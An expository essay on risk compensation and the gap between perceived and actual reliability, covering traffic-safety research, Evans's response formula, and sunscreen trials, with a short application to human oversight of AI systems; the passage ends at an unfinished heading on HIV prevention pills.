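# Perceived and Actual Reliability: What Makes People Relax Their Precautions

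## Reliability, belief about reliability, and compensation

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take less care, or more risk, when they believe that something has become safer. People do not compensate for a safety gain they do not perceive, which *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* illustrates by contrasting two improvements to a car. A driver whose car gets better brakes feels the difference at the first junction and may begin to drive faster or brake later. A shatterproof windscreen also makes the car safer, but it does not change how the car feels to drive, so the driver carries on as before.

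In 1938 Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin as before (quoted in Leonard Evans, *Measures to improve traffic safety*, 2004).

How safe something is can differ from how safe people believe it is. Actual reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under the conditions in which people use it, and the actual error rate, p, is how often it does not. Perceived reliability is how often the user believes the system is correct, and the believed error rate, b, is how often the user believes it is wrong. If a system gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and its user thinks it gets 1 in 100 wrong, then p is 0.05, b is 0.01, and the user overtrusts the system. A user is calibrated when b equals p.

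The engineering effect of a safety measure is the gain it would bring if nobody changed their behavior. Compensation is a reduction in care, or an increase in risk-taking, in response to a believed gain in safety. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund spoke of people "using up" the additional safety. Road researchers also use the broader term behavioral adaptation, which covers every change of behavior that a measure triggers, including changes for the better, as Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Feedback is evidence about risk that a person gets from experience, such as a shorter stopping distance, a sunburn or a failed test. Oversight is when a person checks and monitors a system's work and intervenes in it, and it is the main form that care takes once a machine does the task.

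### Peltzman, Wilde and their critics

The modern argument dates from 1975, when the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman published *Regulation of Automobile Safety*. Since the mid-1960s, US regulators had required safety devices in new cars, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and padded instrument panels. Peltzman (1975) used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, and found that they had made no difference. Accidents had become less harmful to drivers but more frequent, and some deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians. He described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

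Peltzman explained this with ordinary price theory. Drivers want safety, but they also want speed and excitement, which he called driving intensity, and more intensity makes them less safe. A device that makes crashes less deadly reduces the danger of driving intensely, so a rational driver will drive more intensely. The driver may still end up safer than before. As Vrolix points out, the theory does not determine how much of the safety gain the driver gives up.

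Other researchers soon contested the result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and argued that figures Peltzman had left out showed the standards were saving lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering effects far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the original model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. Peltzman later called the seat-belt research "primitive" in an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said that his critics dispute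 the size of the response and not the basic theory. Robertson is a partial exception, since he also thought the theory of driver behavior had no empirical support.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. In his theory, each person has a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose by taking chances. When the risk they perceive differs from this target, they adjust their behavior until the two match. The combined adjustments of all road users produce the accident rate, which affects the risk people perceive after a delay. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), which sets out the theory, compares the process to a thermostat. A faulty switch makes the temperature of a house swing more widely, but only a new setting changes the average. The theory implies that better brakes and wider roads bring no lasting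 fall in accidents per hour of driving, because that requires a change in the risk people are willing to accept.

The theory has one exception, which matters more than the rule for understanding perceived reliability. If people consistently misjudge a risk, the actual risk can stay above or below their target, just as a thermostat that always reads two degrees too high keeps a house two degrees too cold.

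Evans has been the theory's harshest critic. Deaths per mile on American roads were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and risk also differs enormously between types of road and between countries, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk. Wilde's defenders can reply that the theory concerns risk per hour, not per mile, but the risk of death per hour would have stayed level over those years only if average speeds had risen tenfold. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless, 2002), a debate in the *British Medical Journal*, sets out both sides. The side opposing the theory argues that drivers cannot hold a risk constant when they so rarely experience its consequences. It also cites a fall of nearly two-thirds in US car-occupant deaths per distance travelled between 1964 and 1990, and attributes 90 percent of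 the fall to changes to vehicles. Vrolix reports a different complaint, that Wilde never explained how people set their target or how a researcher could measure it.

Compensation can happen without homeostasis. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a paper on behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes compensation, an observable pattern in which a protective act leads to a riskier one, from homeostasis, a mental mechanism proposed to explain it. Most researchers now accept that partial compensation is common and full compensation is rare. The statistician Smeed took much the same position in 1949, writing that there would nearly always be a tendency to compensate but that he saw no reason for it to cancel every gain exactly.

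Some findings come close to full compensation. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. About 270 of them switched to a car with airbags, and a similar number to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips. But the original sample included only 32 accidents with a possible or evident injury, against 614 with property damage alone, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

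### Evans's formula

If the dispute is about size, it helps to have a measure of size. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, proposed a simple one:

actual change = (1 + f) × engineering change

Both changes are fractional reductions in some harm, such as deaths. Evans called f a feedback parameter, but "response parameter" avoids confusion with feedback meaning evidence from experience. Suppose engineers expect a measure to cut deaths by 20 percent.

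If f = 0, nobody changes their behavior and deaths fall by the full 20 percent. Evans's example is the protective beam inside a car door, which most road users do not know about.

If f = −0.5, people use up half the gain and deaths fall by 10 percent. Evans put f for studded winter tires between 0 and −1. Swedish drivers with these tires took a curve faster than drivers without them, but still kept a larger margin against skidding. In a 1976 experiment, Evans and Herman set a car to accelerate either strongly or weakly and asked drivers to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The stronger setting gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. They used up about three quarters of the gain, which corresponds to an f of roughly −0.74 if safety is measured in seconds of margin.

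If f = −1, compensation cancels the whole safety gain and deaths do not change. Evans put traffic signals in this class because a study found that new signals changed the types of crashes at a junction but not the total number. This failure is less surprising than it sounds, because authorities install signals mainly to reduce delay.

When f is below −1, the measure does harm. With f = −1.5, a measure that should have cut deaths by 20 percent raises them by 10 percent. Evans's clearest case is the painted pedestrian crosswalk. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 marked crosswalks and 31 in 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crosswalks, but after adjusting for that, the rate was still about twice as high. The paint seems to have given pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior didn't justify.

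Values above 0 are also possible. Fastening a seat belt may remind drivers that crashes happen, and so lead them to drive more carefully.

Evans thought the data for most measures were too uncertain to give f an exact value, and estimates for seat belts vary widely. In 1991 he put f for compulsory belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2, which means almost no compensation. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object to the kind of evidence behind such figures. Crash tests and police accident reports suggest that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole populations find a reduction of about 10 percent. Taking 50 percent as the engineering effect and 10 percent as the actual change would make f about −0.8, but this would overstate the compensation, because careful drivers are more likely to wear belts in the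 first place and accident reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash. Evans had tried to allow for the difference between wearers and non-wearers. After fifty years of research, there is still no agreement on how large the compensation is.

Even a precise f would measure only the size of the response, not its cause. Evans was explicit about this, and disliked the term "risk compensation" because the name itself assumes an explanation. The model in Winston and colleagues separates the change in behavior from its effect on risk. In simplified form, an airbag changes the risk of injury directly, by β₁, and also changes the driver's speed, by β₃; each unit of speed adds β₂ to the risk. The total effect is then β₁ + β₂β₃, and Evans's f equals β₂β₃ divided by β₁. The whole behavioral response is β₃. Winston and colleagues explain it much as Peltzman did: an airbag makes driving fast less dangerous,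 so a driver who weighs speed against safety may choose to drive faster. But the size of β₃ alone would not show whether the driver had judged the airbag's protection correctly or had a vague and mistaken idea of it.

The formula also cannot describe cases where people's beliefs change but the equipment does not. Evans gave a thought experiment with two cars. One cannot be damaged and keeps its occupants from all harm, while the other carries dynamite that will explode at the slightest impact. People would obviously drive them differently, and Evans added that they would do so even if the cars were identical and the drivers merely believed the story. The engineering change would then be zero, so the formula gives an actual change of zero for every value of f, although the accident rates of the two cars would surely differ. Describing such a case requires a separate variable for the believed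 level of safety.

### From actual reliability to harm

In 1982, Dieter Klebelsberg distinguished objective safety, which is how safe people actually are, from subjective safety, which is how safe they feel. In his model, traffic becomes safer when objective safety rises faster than subjective safety, and more dangerous when subjective safety rises faster. Vrolix gives the example of a road junction with poor visibility. Improving the view makes the junction objectively safer, but drivers also feel safer and approach it faster, so the accident rate may go up.

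The model also covers cases where people overestimate a danger. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries immediately fell sharply. Drivers had expected the change to be more dangerous than it was. Within about a year they had learned otherwise, and accident rates returned to their earlier levels. A false belief and enough feedback to correct it can explain this pattern without a fixed target level of risk, though Wilde counted the pattern as evidence for homeostasis.

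Klebelsberg's two kinds of safety have no common unit, so it is hard to say in practice which has risen faster. A system that gives right or wrong answers is easier to deal with, because the actual error rate p and the believed error rate b are both plain frequencies and anyone who knows both can compare them. The path from a technical improvement to its results then runs as follows:

actual reliability → signals → perceived reliability → care taken → harm

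Users seldom observe p, so they form b from signals such as the feel of a brake pedal, a published test score, the confident tone of an answer or the memory of a past failure. How much care they take depends on b, on how burdensome that care is and on how serious an error would be. Harm depends on both care and p. Each of these links can fail separately. For example, users may get no signal of a large improvement, as with the door beam, or a strong signal when nothing has improved, as with the painted crosswalk.

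With artificial intelligence, care is mostly oversight, and the harm comes from escaped errors, those the system makes and the checker misses. The number of escaped errors is the number of uses times p times the share of errors missed. In an invented example, an AI system does 1,000 tasks with an error rate of 10 percent, and its user catches 80 of the 100 errors, so 20 escape. A new version halves the error rate. If the user checked as carefully as before, 10 errors would escape. But the user notices the improvement, checks less, and catches half of the 50 errors, so 25 escape. In Evans's terms, the engineering change is a 50 percent reduction, the actual change is a 25 percent increase, and f is −1.5. The break-even catch rate is 60 percent, at which the new version lets through 20 errors, as many as the old one.

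People can also use a product more often when it becomes safer or more reliable. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a hypothetical cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers respond by smoking twice as much, so the risk to each smoker does not change. Similarly, if the user of the improved AI system trusts it with 2,000 tasks instead of 1,000 and still catches half of its errors, 50 errors escape, compared with 20 before the improvement, even though the system is twice as reliable on each task.

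## Which safety improvements drivers respond to

According to Vrolix's summary, Lund and O'Neill proposed in 1986 that drivers respond to safety improvements whose effects they can feel. Changes that make crashes less likely often alter how the car feels on an ordinary trip. Studded tires, for example, grip better on every icy bend, and drivers who feel this directly and immediately may start to drive differently. Changes that only protect people during a crash usually give no such feedback. Most drivers never learn from experience how well an airbag works, because it does nothing on trips that end safely. Lund and O'Neill therefore expected drivers to compensate for better brakes and tires but not for airbags, and their own statistical analyses were consistent with this.

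The rule assumes that the improvements drivers notice are the same ones that prevent crashes. They often are, but antilock brakes feel like ordinary brakes until the wheels are about to lock, and drivers feel a seat belt against their chest throughout the trip even though it doesn't prevent crashes.

Evans saw much the same pattern in the road data he reviewed for *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*. He knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response, and he found little sign of an important response to visible changes that affect only the risk of death or serious injury. But he explained the pattern by what motivates drivers, whereas Lund and O'Neill explained it by what drivers perceive. Criminologists generally hold that the probability of punishment deters people more than its severity. Evans thought the same applied on the road, where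 the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the risk of dying does. On this view, drivers ignore an airbag because death in a crash already seemed too remote to affect how they drove.

### Perception, motive and opportunity

Vrolix sets out four conditions for compensation that Hedlund named in the lecture quoted earlier. Visibility means that the driver notices the change. Effect means that the change affects the driver, either physically, by making the car easier to handle, or mentally, by making the driver feel safer. The first two conditions mainly concern perception. Motivation means that the driver wants something that riskier driving would bring, such as a shorter trip. Control concerns opportunity, because people cannot compensate if rules or equipment tightly restrict their behavior. Drivers have a lot of freedom because the police do not enforce most traffic laws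 rigorously.

Elvik (2004) thought theories of risk compensation were too vague to test and replaced them with six narrower hypotheses, adapted from work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen. Each describes a circumstance that makes people more likely to change their behavior.

| Compensation is more likely when | What this mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| drivers can easily notice the measure | Perception |
| drivers already adjust to the risk it reduces, for example by slowing down on a narrow road that engineers then widen | Perception and motive |
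| the engineering effect is large | Perception, since large changes are easier to notice |
| the measure prevents crashes and does not merely make injuries less severe | Perception (Lund and O'Neill) or motive (Evans) |
| a crash would probably cause little material damage | Motive |
| drivers gain something by changing their behavior | Motive |

None of the six is directly about opportunity, which *Hypotheses on risk compensation* (Bjoernskau, 1994) treats as a separate question. A driver needs both a motive to compensate and a way to do it. The paper adds that drivers can compensate before a trip, during it, or through unconscious adjustments of speed and attention. A driver with better brakes might decide to go out in the snow, follow the next car more closely, or pay less attention. A study that measures only speed would miss all three of these changes.

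Drivers also have a stronger motive to go faster than to be safer. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* points out that driving faster gets the driver there sooner, an immediate benefit, while a gain in safety might mean one accident of a certain type every 150 years instead of every 100, which no driver could detect from experience.

### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They also shorten stopping distances on most surfaces. In 1986 a German researcher used past crashes to predict that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent, but the results on the road were disappointing. According to Issues in Science and Technology, American insurers received about 8 claims per 100 vehicles for both 1991 models without antilock brakes and 1992 models with them.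 The average claim was also about the same, at $2,215 for the 1991 models and $2,293 for the 1992 models.

The best test of whether drivers had offset the safety benefit of antilock brakes took place in Munich, where researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without the brakes. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* states the hypothesis, taken from Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

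The drivers with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vrolix reports that they also drove faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups were different kinds of driver to begin with, a problem that affects most other studies of car safety.

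The brakes probably still reduced total harm, because, as Evans noted, the crashes they seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. In his formula, f would be about −1 for the number of crashes but between −1 and 0 for harm.

Some of the response seems to have come from drivers trusting the brakes too much. In a further year of accidents at the same company, the researchers found no difference in the overall rate, but the taxis with antilock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads. Evans thought the drivers had relaxed their caution on snow and ice by more than the brakes justified. The researchers listed six ways in which drivers compensated, including overestimating safety in certain conditions and paying less attention because they felt safer.

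Sagberg and colleagues (1997) compared antilock brakes with airbags in taxis driving to Oslo airport, which tested Lund and O'Neill's rule more directly. They filmed 213 taxis on the road, then matched the recordings to questionnaires that the drivers filled in at the airport. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, against 2.8 seconds for taxis without them, a difference of about 13 meters at 80 kilometers an hour. The researchers found no comparable effect of airbags, as the rule predicts.

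The Oslo study, however, did not assign cars to drivers at random. Drivers with antilock brakes also changed lanes less and wore seat belts less often, and further analysis suggested that other features of the drivers or their cars might explain these two differences. Such features could also explain some of the difference in headway. Antilock brakes made no difference to speed, perhaps because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own.

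Taxi drivers may also be unusual. They brake far more often than most people, so they have more chances to learn what their brakes can do, and they have a financial reason to hurry. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) studied ordinary drivers. The researchers measured the speeds of passing cars at several sites in Ohio with a laser gun and filmed their license plates to look up which ones had antilock brakes. Cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, but none of the differences was statistically significant, on wet or dry roads. The researchers concluded that drivers do not adapt to antilock brakes in real traffic. That conclusion is too strong, because they did not measure headways, the one thing that differed in Oslo.

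Many drivers may not have known enough about antilock brakes to respond to them. In a national telephone survey for the same research program, most people had heard of them, but many did not know what they did or whether their own car had them. Drivers seem to respond once they have been shown what the brakes do. Vrolix describes an experiment with 81 Canadians, in which those who had been shown how much control antilock brakes gave them went faster around a curve and pressed the brake pedal harder than those who had not. Another account of track tests, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that drivers who had practiced with the brakes on wet surfaces went slightly faster afterwards, and that their emergency stopping distance was no shorter than with standard brakes.

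Drivers who know more about a safety device can also have fewer accidents. For *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, Broughton and Baughan (2000) sent questionnaires to 80,000 British car owners. About 21,000 replied, reporting 1,684 accidents. After adjustment for mileage, age and other differences, drivers with antilock brakes had about 3 percent fewer accidents than drivers without them, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 12 percent fewer to 7 percent more. Among drivers with antilock brakes, those who knew more about the brakes had fewer accidents. They may have known how to use the brakes in an emergency, or understood their limits. In American tests, for example, antilock brakes lengthened stopping distances on loose gravel by about 27 percent. Feeling that a device works can therefore make drivers less safe, while understanding when it works can make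 them safer.

Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* compared the 1991 versions of seven General Motors models, which lacked antilock brakes, with the 1992 versions, which had them. In Texas, the ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes was 0.251 for the 1991 cars and 0.186 for the 1992 cars, or 0.74 times as high. Part of this drop was unrelated to antilock brakes, because the ratio for other 1992 models was also 0.90 times that for 1991 models. Dividing 0.74 by 0.90 gives 0.82, an 18 percent lower relative risk on wet roads. Over five states, the reduction was 10 percent.

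This is a relative measure, so it would also fall if the brakes did nothing on wet roads but drivers had more crashes on dry ones. To get closer to the absolute risk, Evans used side impacts as a baseline, assuming that antilock brakes do not affect them. By this measure, cars with antilock brakes were 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in rear impacts may reflect compensation, but it could also occur if drivers with antilock brakes behaved exactly as before, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react.

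Evans and Gerrish found better evidence of a change in driving on dry roads, where cars with antilock brakes were 23 percent more likely to run into a moving car ahead. Faster driving or closer following would explain this, but the standard error was 15 percentage points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

### Stability control and warning systems

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, often before the driver has reacted. It should be a good test of Lund and O'Neill's rule, because it prevents crashes but gives almost no feedback on an ordinary trip. Drivers should respond less to stability control than to stronger brakes if they compensate for what they notice, but the lack of feedback should not matter if they compensate for any fall in the risk of a crash.

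Matthes (2013) analyzed a large set of accidents in Germany and found that stability control benefits other road users by reducing the damage in accidents that they cause. This suggests that drivers did not use up the whole safety gain. But Matthes found the same benefit for antilock brakes, so the result does not show that drivers respond less to stability control, the system they cannot feel. Comparing speeds and headways with and without stability control would be a better test.

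Warning systems are much easier to notice because they beep and flash. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, matched all speeding tickets in Israel in 2018 to 6,318 car models, covering 2.6 million cars. They studied warnings for leaving the lane, getting too close to the car ahead and nearby pedestrians. Their estimates imply that models with one of these systems received about 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets than comparable models without it. After the researchers adjusted for the number of parking tickets each model received, the link held only for models whose drivers were prone to breaking rules.

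This fits the idea that drivers need a motive as well as a signal to compensate, since those who already want to speed have the most use for extra protection. But the data are for car models, not individual drivers, and people who like to drive fast may simply prefer the models that come with these systems.

### When drivers expect more danger

Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967, described earlier, is the reverse case. Drivers expected more danger and had fewer accidents until their fear wore off. Iceland's switch also led to a substantial drop in deaths. Evans put both switches in the category where f is below −1, because engineers would have expected more accidents if nobody had changed their behavior, but drivers took so much extra care that there were fewer.

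The switch met nearly all of Hedlund's conditions. Every driver knew about it, every junction was a reminder, and anyone could respond by slowing down. People could also easily picture crashing into oncoming traffic, unlike the small change in risk from a new piece of equipment. But the switch changed more than people's beliefs, and publicity, policing or people choosing to stay at home could account for some of the fall.

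Drivers in Sweden soon relaxed because their trips were uneventful. On icy roads, however, drivers keep feeling the wheels slip, so they have a continuing reason to be careful. Evans reported that the risk of serious injury and death falls as roads become more slippery, even though the number of crashes may rise. He thought drivers take more care when their brakes work less well.

### Seat belts

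Lund and O'Neill's rule implies that seat belts should have little effect on driving, because belts protect people in a crash but do not prevent one. Researchers have looked for an effect mainly in pedestrian and cyclist deaths. A driver's belt cannot protect people outside the car, so if more pedestrians and cyclists die after a belt law, drivers may have become less careful.

Several studies have found that more pedestrians and cyclists were hurt or killed after seat belt laws took effect. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain's law came into force in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. They said that other factors might have been involved. Other researchers reanalyzed British data and disagreed about the size of the increase. Shannon and Szatmari found that part of it disappeared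 once they adjusted for how much people traveled. Dulisse thought that earlier methods had understated it, and estimated that injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rose by 7 to 13 percent.

American studies disagree about which seat belt laws are linked to more deaths outside the car. William Evans and Graham, who analyzed all 50 states from 1975 to 1987, found that belt laws cut deaths in cars by about 8 percent, roughly what engineers had predicted. They also found more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists in states with secondary enforcement, where police could penalize someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping the car for another offense. Calkins and Zlatoper, using 1988 data, found a stronger link to deaths outside the car in states where police could stop a driver for the belt alone. Only their result fits the idea that belts make people drive worse, because stricter laws should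 put more people in belts and so have a larger effect.

Hoyes notes in *Risk homeostasis theory* that a general weakness of comparisons before and after a law is that it is often hard to know what else changed at the same time.

Experiments avoid some of these problems, but their results also conflict. In one study, people drove go-karts around a track with or without a belt, and those who started without one sped up after putting it on. In another, on a Dutch freeway, people who did not normally wear belts drove faster when the experimenter made them wear one, and a follow-up found that new wearers tended to follow other cars more closely. But Leonard Evans cites a test-track study in which drivers did not systematically change speed when they put on or took off a belt. He also cites field studies in which drivers who wore belts only because of a law behaved much as non-wearers would have.

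A go-kart driver who has just gone around the track without a belt can feel the contrast when wearing one, but someone who has worn a belt every day for years probably cannot. Any response to a new belt law might therefore fade as people get used to wearing belts, although the Dutch follow-up found no sign of this.

Overall, the evidence suggests that seat belts change driving very little. The clearest sign is that deaths in cars have fallen by about as much as researchers would expect from the number of new wearers and the protection a belt gives each of them. Drivers therefore seem to offset little of that protection by driving less carefully. The fall in deaths in cars is less informative about the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, and the studies that report more deaths among them are too inconsistent to show whether belts are responsible.

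### Airbags and the people who buy them

Peterson and colleagues (1995) found that injury claims rose for many car models after manufacturers added airbags. They also found that drivers with airbags caused an unusually large share of the fatal crashes in their Virginia sample, and concluded that these drivers were more aggressive. These findings seem to conflict with the rule, which should hold even more clearly for airbags because drivers do nothing to use them and seldom see one inflate.

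Other researchers suspected that the mix of drivers had changed. Harless and Hoffer questioned whether rental cars had distorted the results, since renters may drive differently from owners. Vertlib and colleagues also cite a study that attributed the apparent harm to the kinds of drivers who chose cars with airbags. It found no evidence that the airbags had changed anyone's driving.

Winston and colleagues tried to deal with this by following individual drivers in Washington State and modeling their choice of car and their chance of an accident together. To separate the two, they used insurance discounts and whether a driver had previously owned a car with the same device, assuming that these affect which car people buy but not how likely they are to crash. The second part of this assumption is debatable, because someone who has bought several cars with airbags may be unusually cautious.

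Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy cars with airbags or antilock brakes, so a simple comparison of owners and non-owners would overstate the devices' benefits. Evans thought that riskier drivers in Germany might have been the ones choosing antilock brakes, which would bias the comparison the other way. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the bias always has the same direction.

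Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers compensated for both airbags and antilock brakes, which would contradict Lund and O'Neill. Their data are too weak to show compensation for airbags. They estimated that airbags cut the chance of an accident with an evident injury by about 20 percent, while engineers had predicted up to 40 percent. The standard error was 25 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval would run from a reduction of nearly 70 percent to an increase of nearly 30 percent. That range is compatible with complete compensation or with none.

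Their collision results do not support the idea that airbags make people drive more aggressively either. If airbags had this effect, drivers who had them should have had more collisions. The estimated effect was a decrease, although it was not statistically significant. The researchers had no measurements of speed or following distance, so they had to infer any change in driving from accidents alone.

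The Munich trial assigned cars at random, which avoided the problem that people who buy safer cars may differ from other drivers. But its drivers could feel how the brakes worked, and their response reflected both what they believed about the brakes and what the brakes allowed them to do. To measure the effect of belief alone, researchers have to change what people believe about their protection without changing the protection.

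## Trials that separate real protection from believed protection

Real and believed protection can combine in four ways, and studies of sunscreen, HIV prevention pills, sham AI and medicine bottles together cover all four. In the table, "better" means better than the alternative in the same study.

| | People believe they have better protection | People do not believe it, or do not know |
|---|---|---|
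| **They do have it** | HIV prevention pills in ordinary use; strong sunscreen labeled "high protection"; medicine bottles with child-resistant caps | Strong sunscreen in a trial that hides its strength; strong sunscreen labeled "basic protection" |
| **They do not have it** | A sham AI assistant; a placebo pill that the participant takes for the real drug; weak sunscreen labeled "high protection" (planned, but never tested) | Weak sunscreen labeled "basic protection"; a placebo pill that the participant suspects is a placebo |

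Groups in the same row have the same protection, so if they behave differently, this suggests that their beliefs are the reason. Groups in the same column start with the same belief but have different protection.

### Sunscreen of unknown strength

A sunscreen's sun protection factor, or SPF, measures how well it delays sunburn. By the late 1990s, several studies had found more skin cancer among people who used sunscreen than among people who did not. One proposed explanation was that people who burn more slowly stay in the sun longer. Autier, Doré and colleagues (1999), in *Sunscreen use and duration of sun exposure*, tested this on 87 French and Swiss volunteers aged 18 to 24. Before the 1997 summer holidays, they randomly gave each volunteer SPF 10 or SPF 30 sunscreen without revealing which. They offered no advice about the sun and told the volunteers the study was about how many moles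 they had before and after the holiday.

The SPF 30 group spent an average of 72.6 hours in the sun, 25 percent more than the SPF 10 group's 58.2 hours. The two groups had holidays of about the same length and used about the same amount of sunscreen. The SPF 30 group sunbathed for 3.1 hours a day and the SPF 10 group for 2.6, while the time they spent on other outdoor activities hardly differed. The groups did not differ in sunburn. In Evans's terms, f was close to −1 for sunburn, because the stronger sunscreen should have reduced burning and did not. But only 86 people completed the trial, so it could have missed a modest reduction.

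*Sunscreen use and intentional exposure to ultraviolet A and B radiation* (Autier, Doré and colleagues, 2000) reports a 1998 repeat of the trial, with data from 58 Belgian and French volunteers. The volunteers did not know how strong their sunscreen was, but they could see whether their skin was turning red. On the first two days of sunbathing, the SPF 10 and SPF 30 groups started at the same hour on average. As the holiday went on, the SPF 30 group started earlier in the day and the SPF 10 group started later, when the sun was weaker, as people would if they were learning from experience. They would have learned little on the first day, because reddening takes time to develop and researchers usually judge it 24 hours after exposure. After adjustment for skin type, sunburn and the amount of sunscreen used, the SPF 30 group sunbathed for 33 minutes a day longer than the SPF 10 group (95 percent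 confidence interval 3 to 63 minutes).

The volunteers therefore soon had evidence of how well their sunscreen worked, even though the label was hidden. Some may have concluded that it worked well and stayed out longer because of it, which would be compensation. Others may have had no opinion about the sunscreen and gone indoors whenever their skin felt sore. Records of hours in the sun cannot distinguish these explanations.

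In the repeat trial, the gap between the groups was widest among people who never burned, though there were only 23 of them. Those with SPF 30 sunbathed for a median of 3.0 hours a day and those with SPF 10 for 2.1 hours. Among people who burned at least twice, the median was 3.0 hours in both groups. Autier and colleagues inferred that the absence of sunburn encourages people to stay out longer. But the same gap could appear without that encouragement, because longer exposure causes sunburn. Someone with weak sunscreen can usually avoid burning only by keeping their sessions short, while someone with strong sunscreen can stay out for hours.

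Some volunteers also kept an ultraviolet meter beside them while they sunbathed. The SPF 30 group received about 17 percent more UVB, the light mainly responsible for sunburn, per day of sunbathing, although this could be due to chance. Over the whole holiday, the two groups received almost exactly the same amount. Less of it should have reached the skin of the SPF 30 group, so the equal rates of sunburn are hard to explain unless people applied the sunscreen too thinly for its extra strength to matter.

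Even if the volunteers learned correctly how fast they burned, they learned nothing about their risk of cancer. Autier and colleagues suspected that repeated doses of ultraviolet light too small to cause sunburn contribute to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If so, sunscreen could prevent sunburn, which serves as a warning, without preventing all of the harm. Neither trial followed the volunteers long enough to test this.

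### Changing the label and the sunscreen separately

In *Randomized controlled trial testing the impact of high-protection sunscreens on sun-exposure behavior*, Dupuy and colleagues (2005) gave free sunscreen to 367 people on one-week holidays at four French seaside resorts. One group received SPF 40 labeled "high protection", another received SPF 40 labeled "basic protection", and a third received SPF 12 labeled "basic protection". Nobody knew the actual SPF or the true purpose of the study. Any difference between the two SPF 40 groups would come from the label, and any difference between the two "basic protection" groups would come from the sunscreen.

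A complete design would have had a fourth group, with SPF 12 labeled "high protection". The researchers left it out for ethical reasons, since it meant telling people that a weak sunscreen was strong, and anyone who believed this might have burned. Only this group would have had false confidence, so the trial cannot show whether people who overtrust a weak sunscreen stay out too long, or how quickly sunburn corrects them.

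Neither the sunscreen's strength nor its label increased the time people spent sunbathing. Those with SPF 40 sunbathed for 12.9 hours over the week, and those with SPF 12 for 14.6 hours (P = 0.06). The P value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about three and a half hours less with SPF 40 to almost no difference. The trial was large enough to rule out an increase like the one in the earlier trials, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the conflicting results.

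One possible reason is that the participants differed. Many 18-to-24-year-olds go on holiday to get a tan, so they have a strong motive to use any extra time sunscreen gives them. A wider range of adults may go to the beach for other reasons and leave at lunchtime. Dupuy and colleagues allowed that stronger sunscreen might prolong exposure in particular groups. The length of the holiday may matter too. The volunteers in the first trial were away for almost three weeks, which gave them more time to learn how quickly they burned and change their habits.

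People at the resorts may also have compensated by using less sunscreen. Those with SPF 40 used a median of 30 grams, against 109 grams for those with SPF 12, whereas in the earlier trials both groups used similar amounts. Perhaps they saw that they were not burning and stopped reapplying it. But a strong sunscreen can also be thicker and less pleasant to spread, which would lead people to use less of it whatever they believed. The SPF 40 group still kept much of the benefit, since 14 percent of them burned, compared with 24 percent of the SPF 12 group.

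The result for the label is harder to interpret. A label can change behavior only if people read it and believe it. The words "high protection" on a free tube of sunscreen may not have changed what people believed, or their beliefs may have changed without affecting how long they stayed on the beach.

### HIV prevention pills

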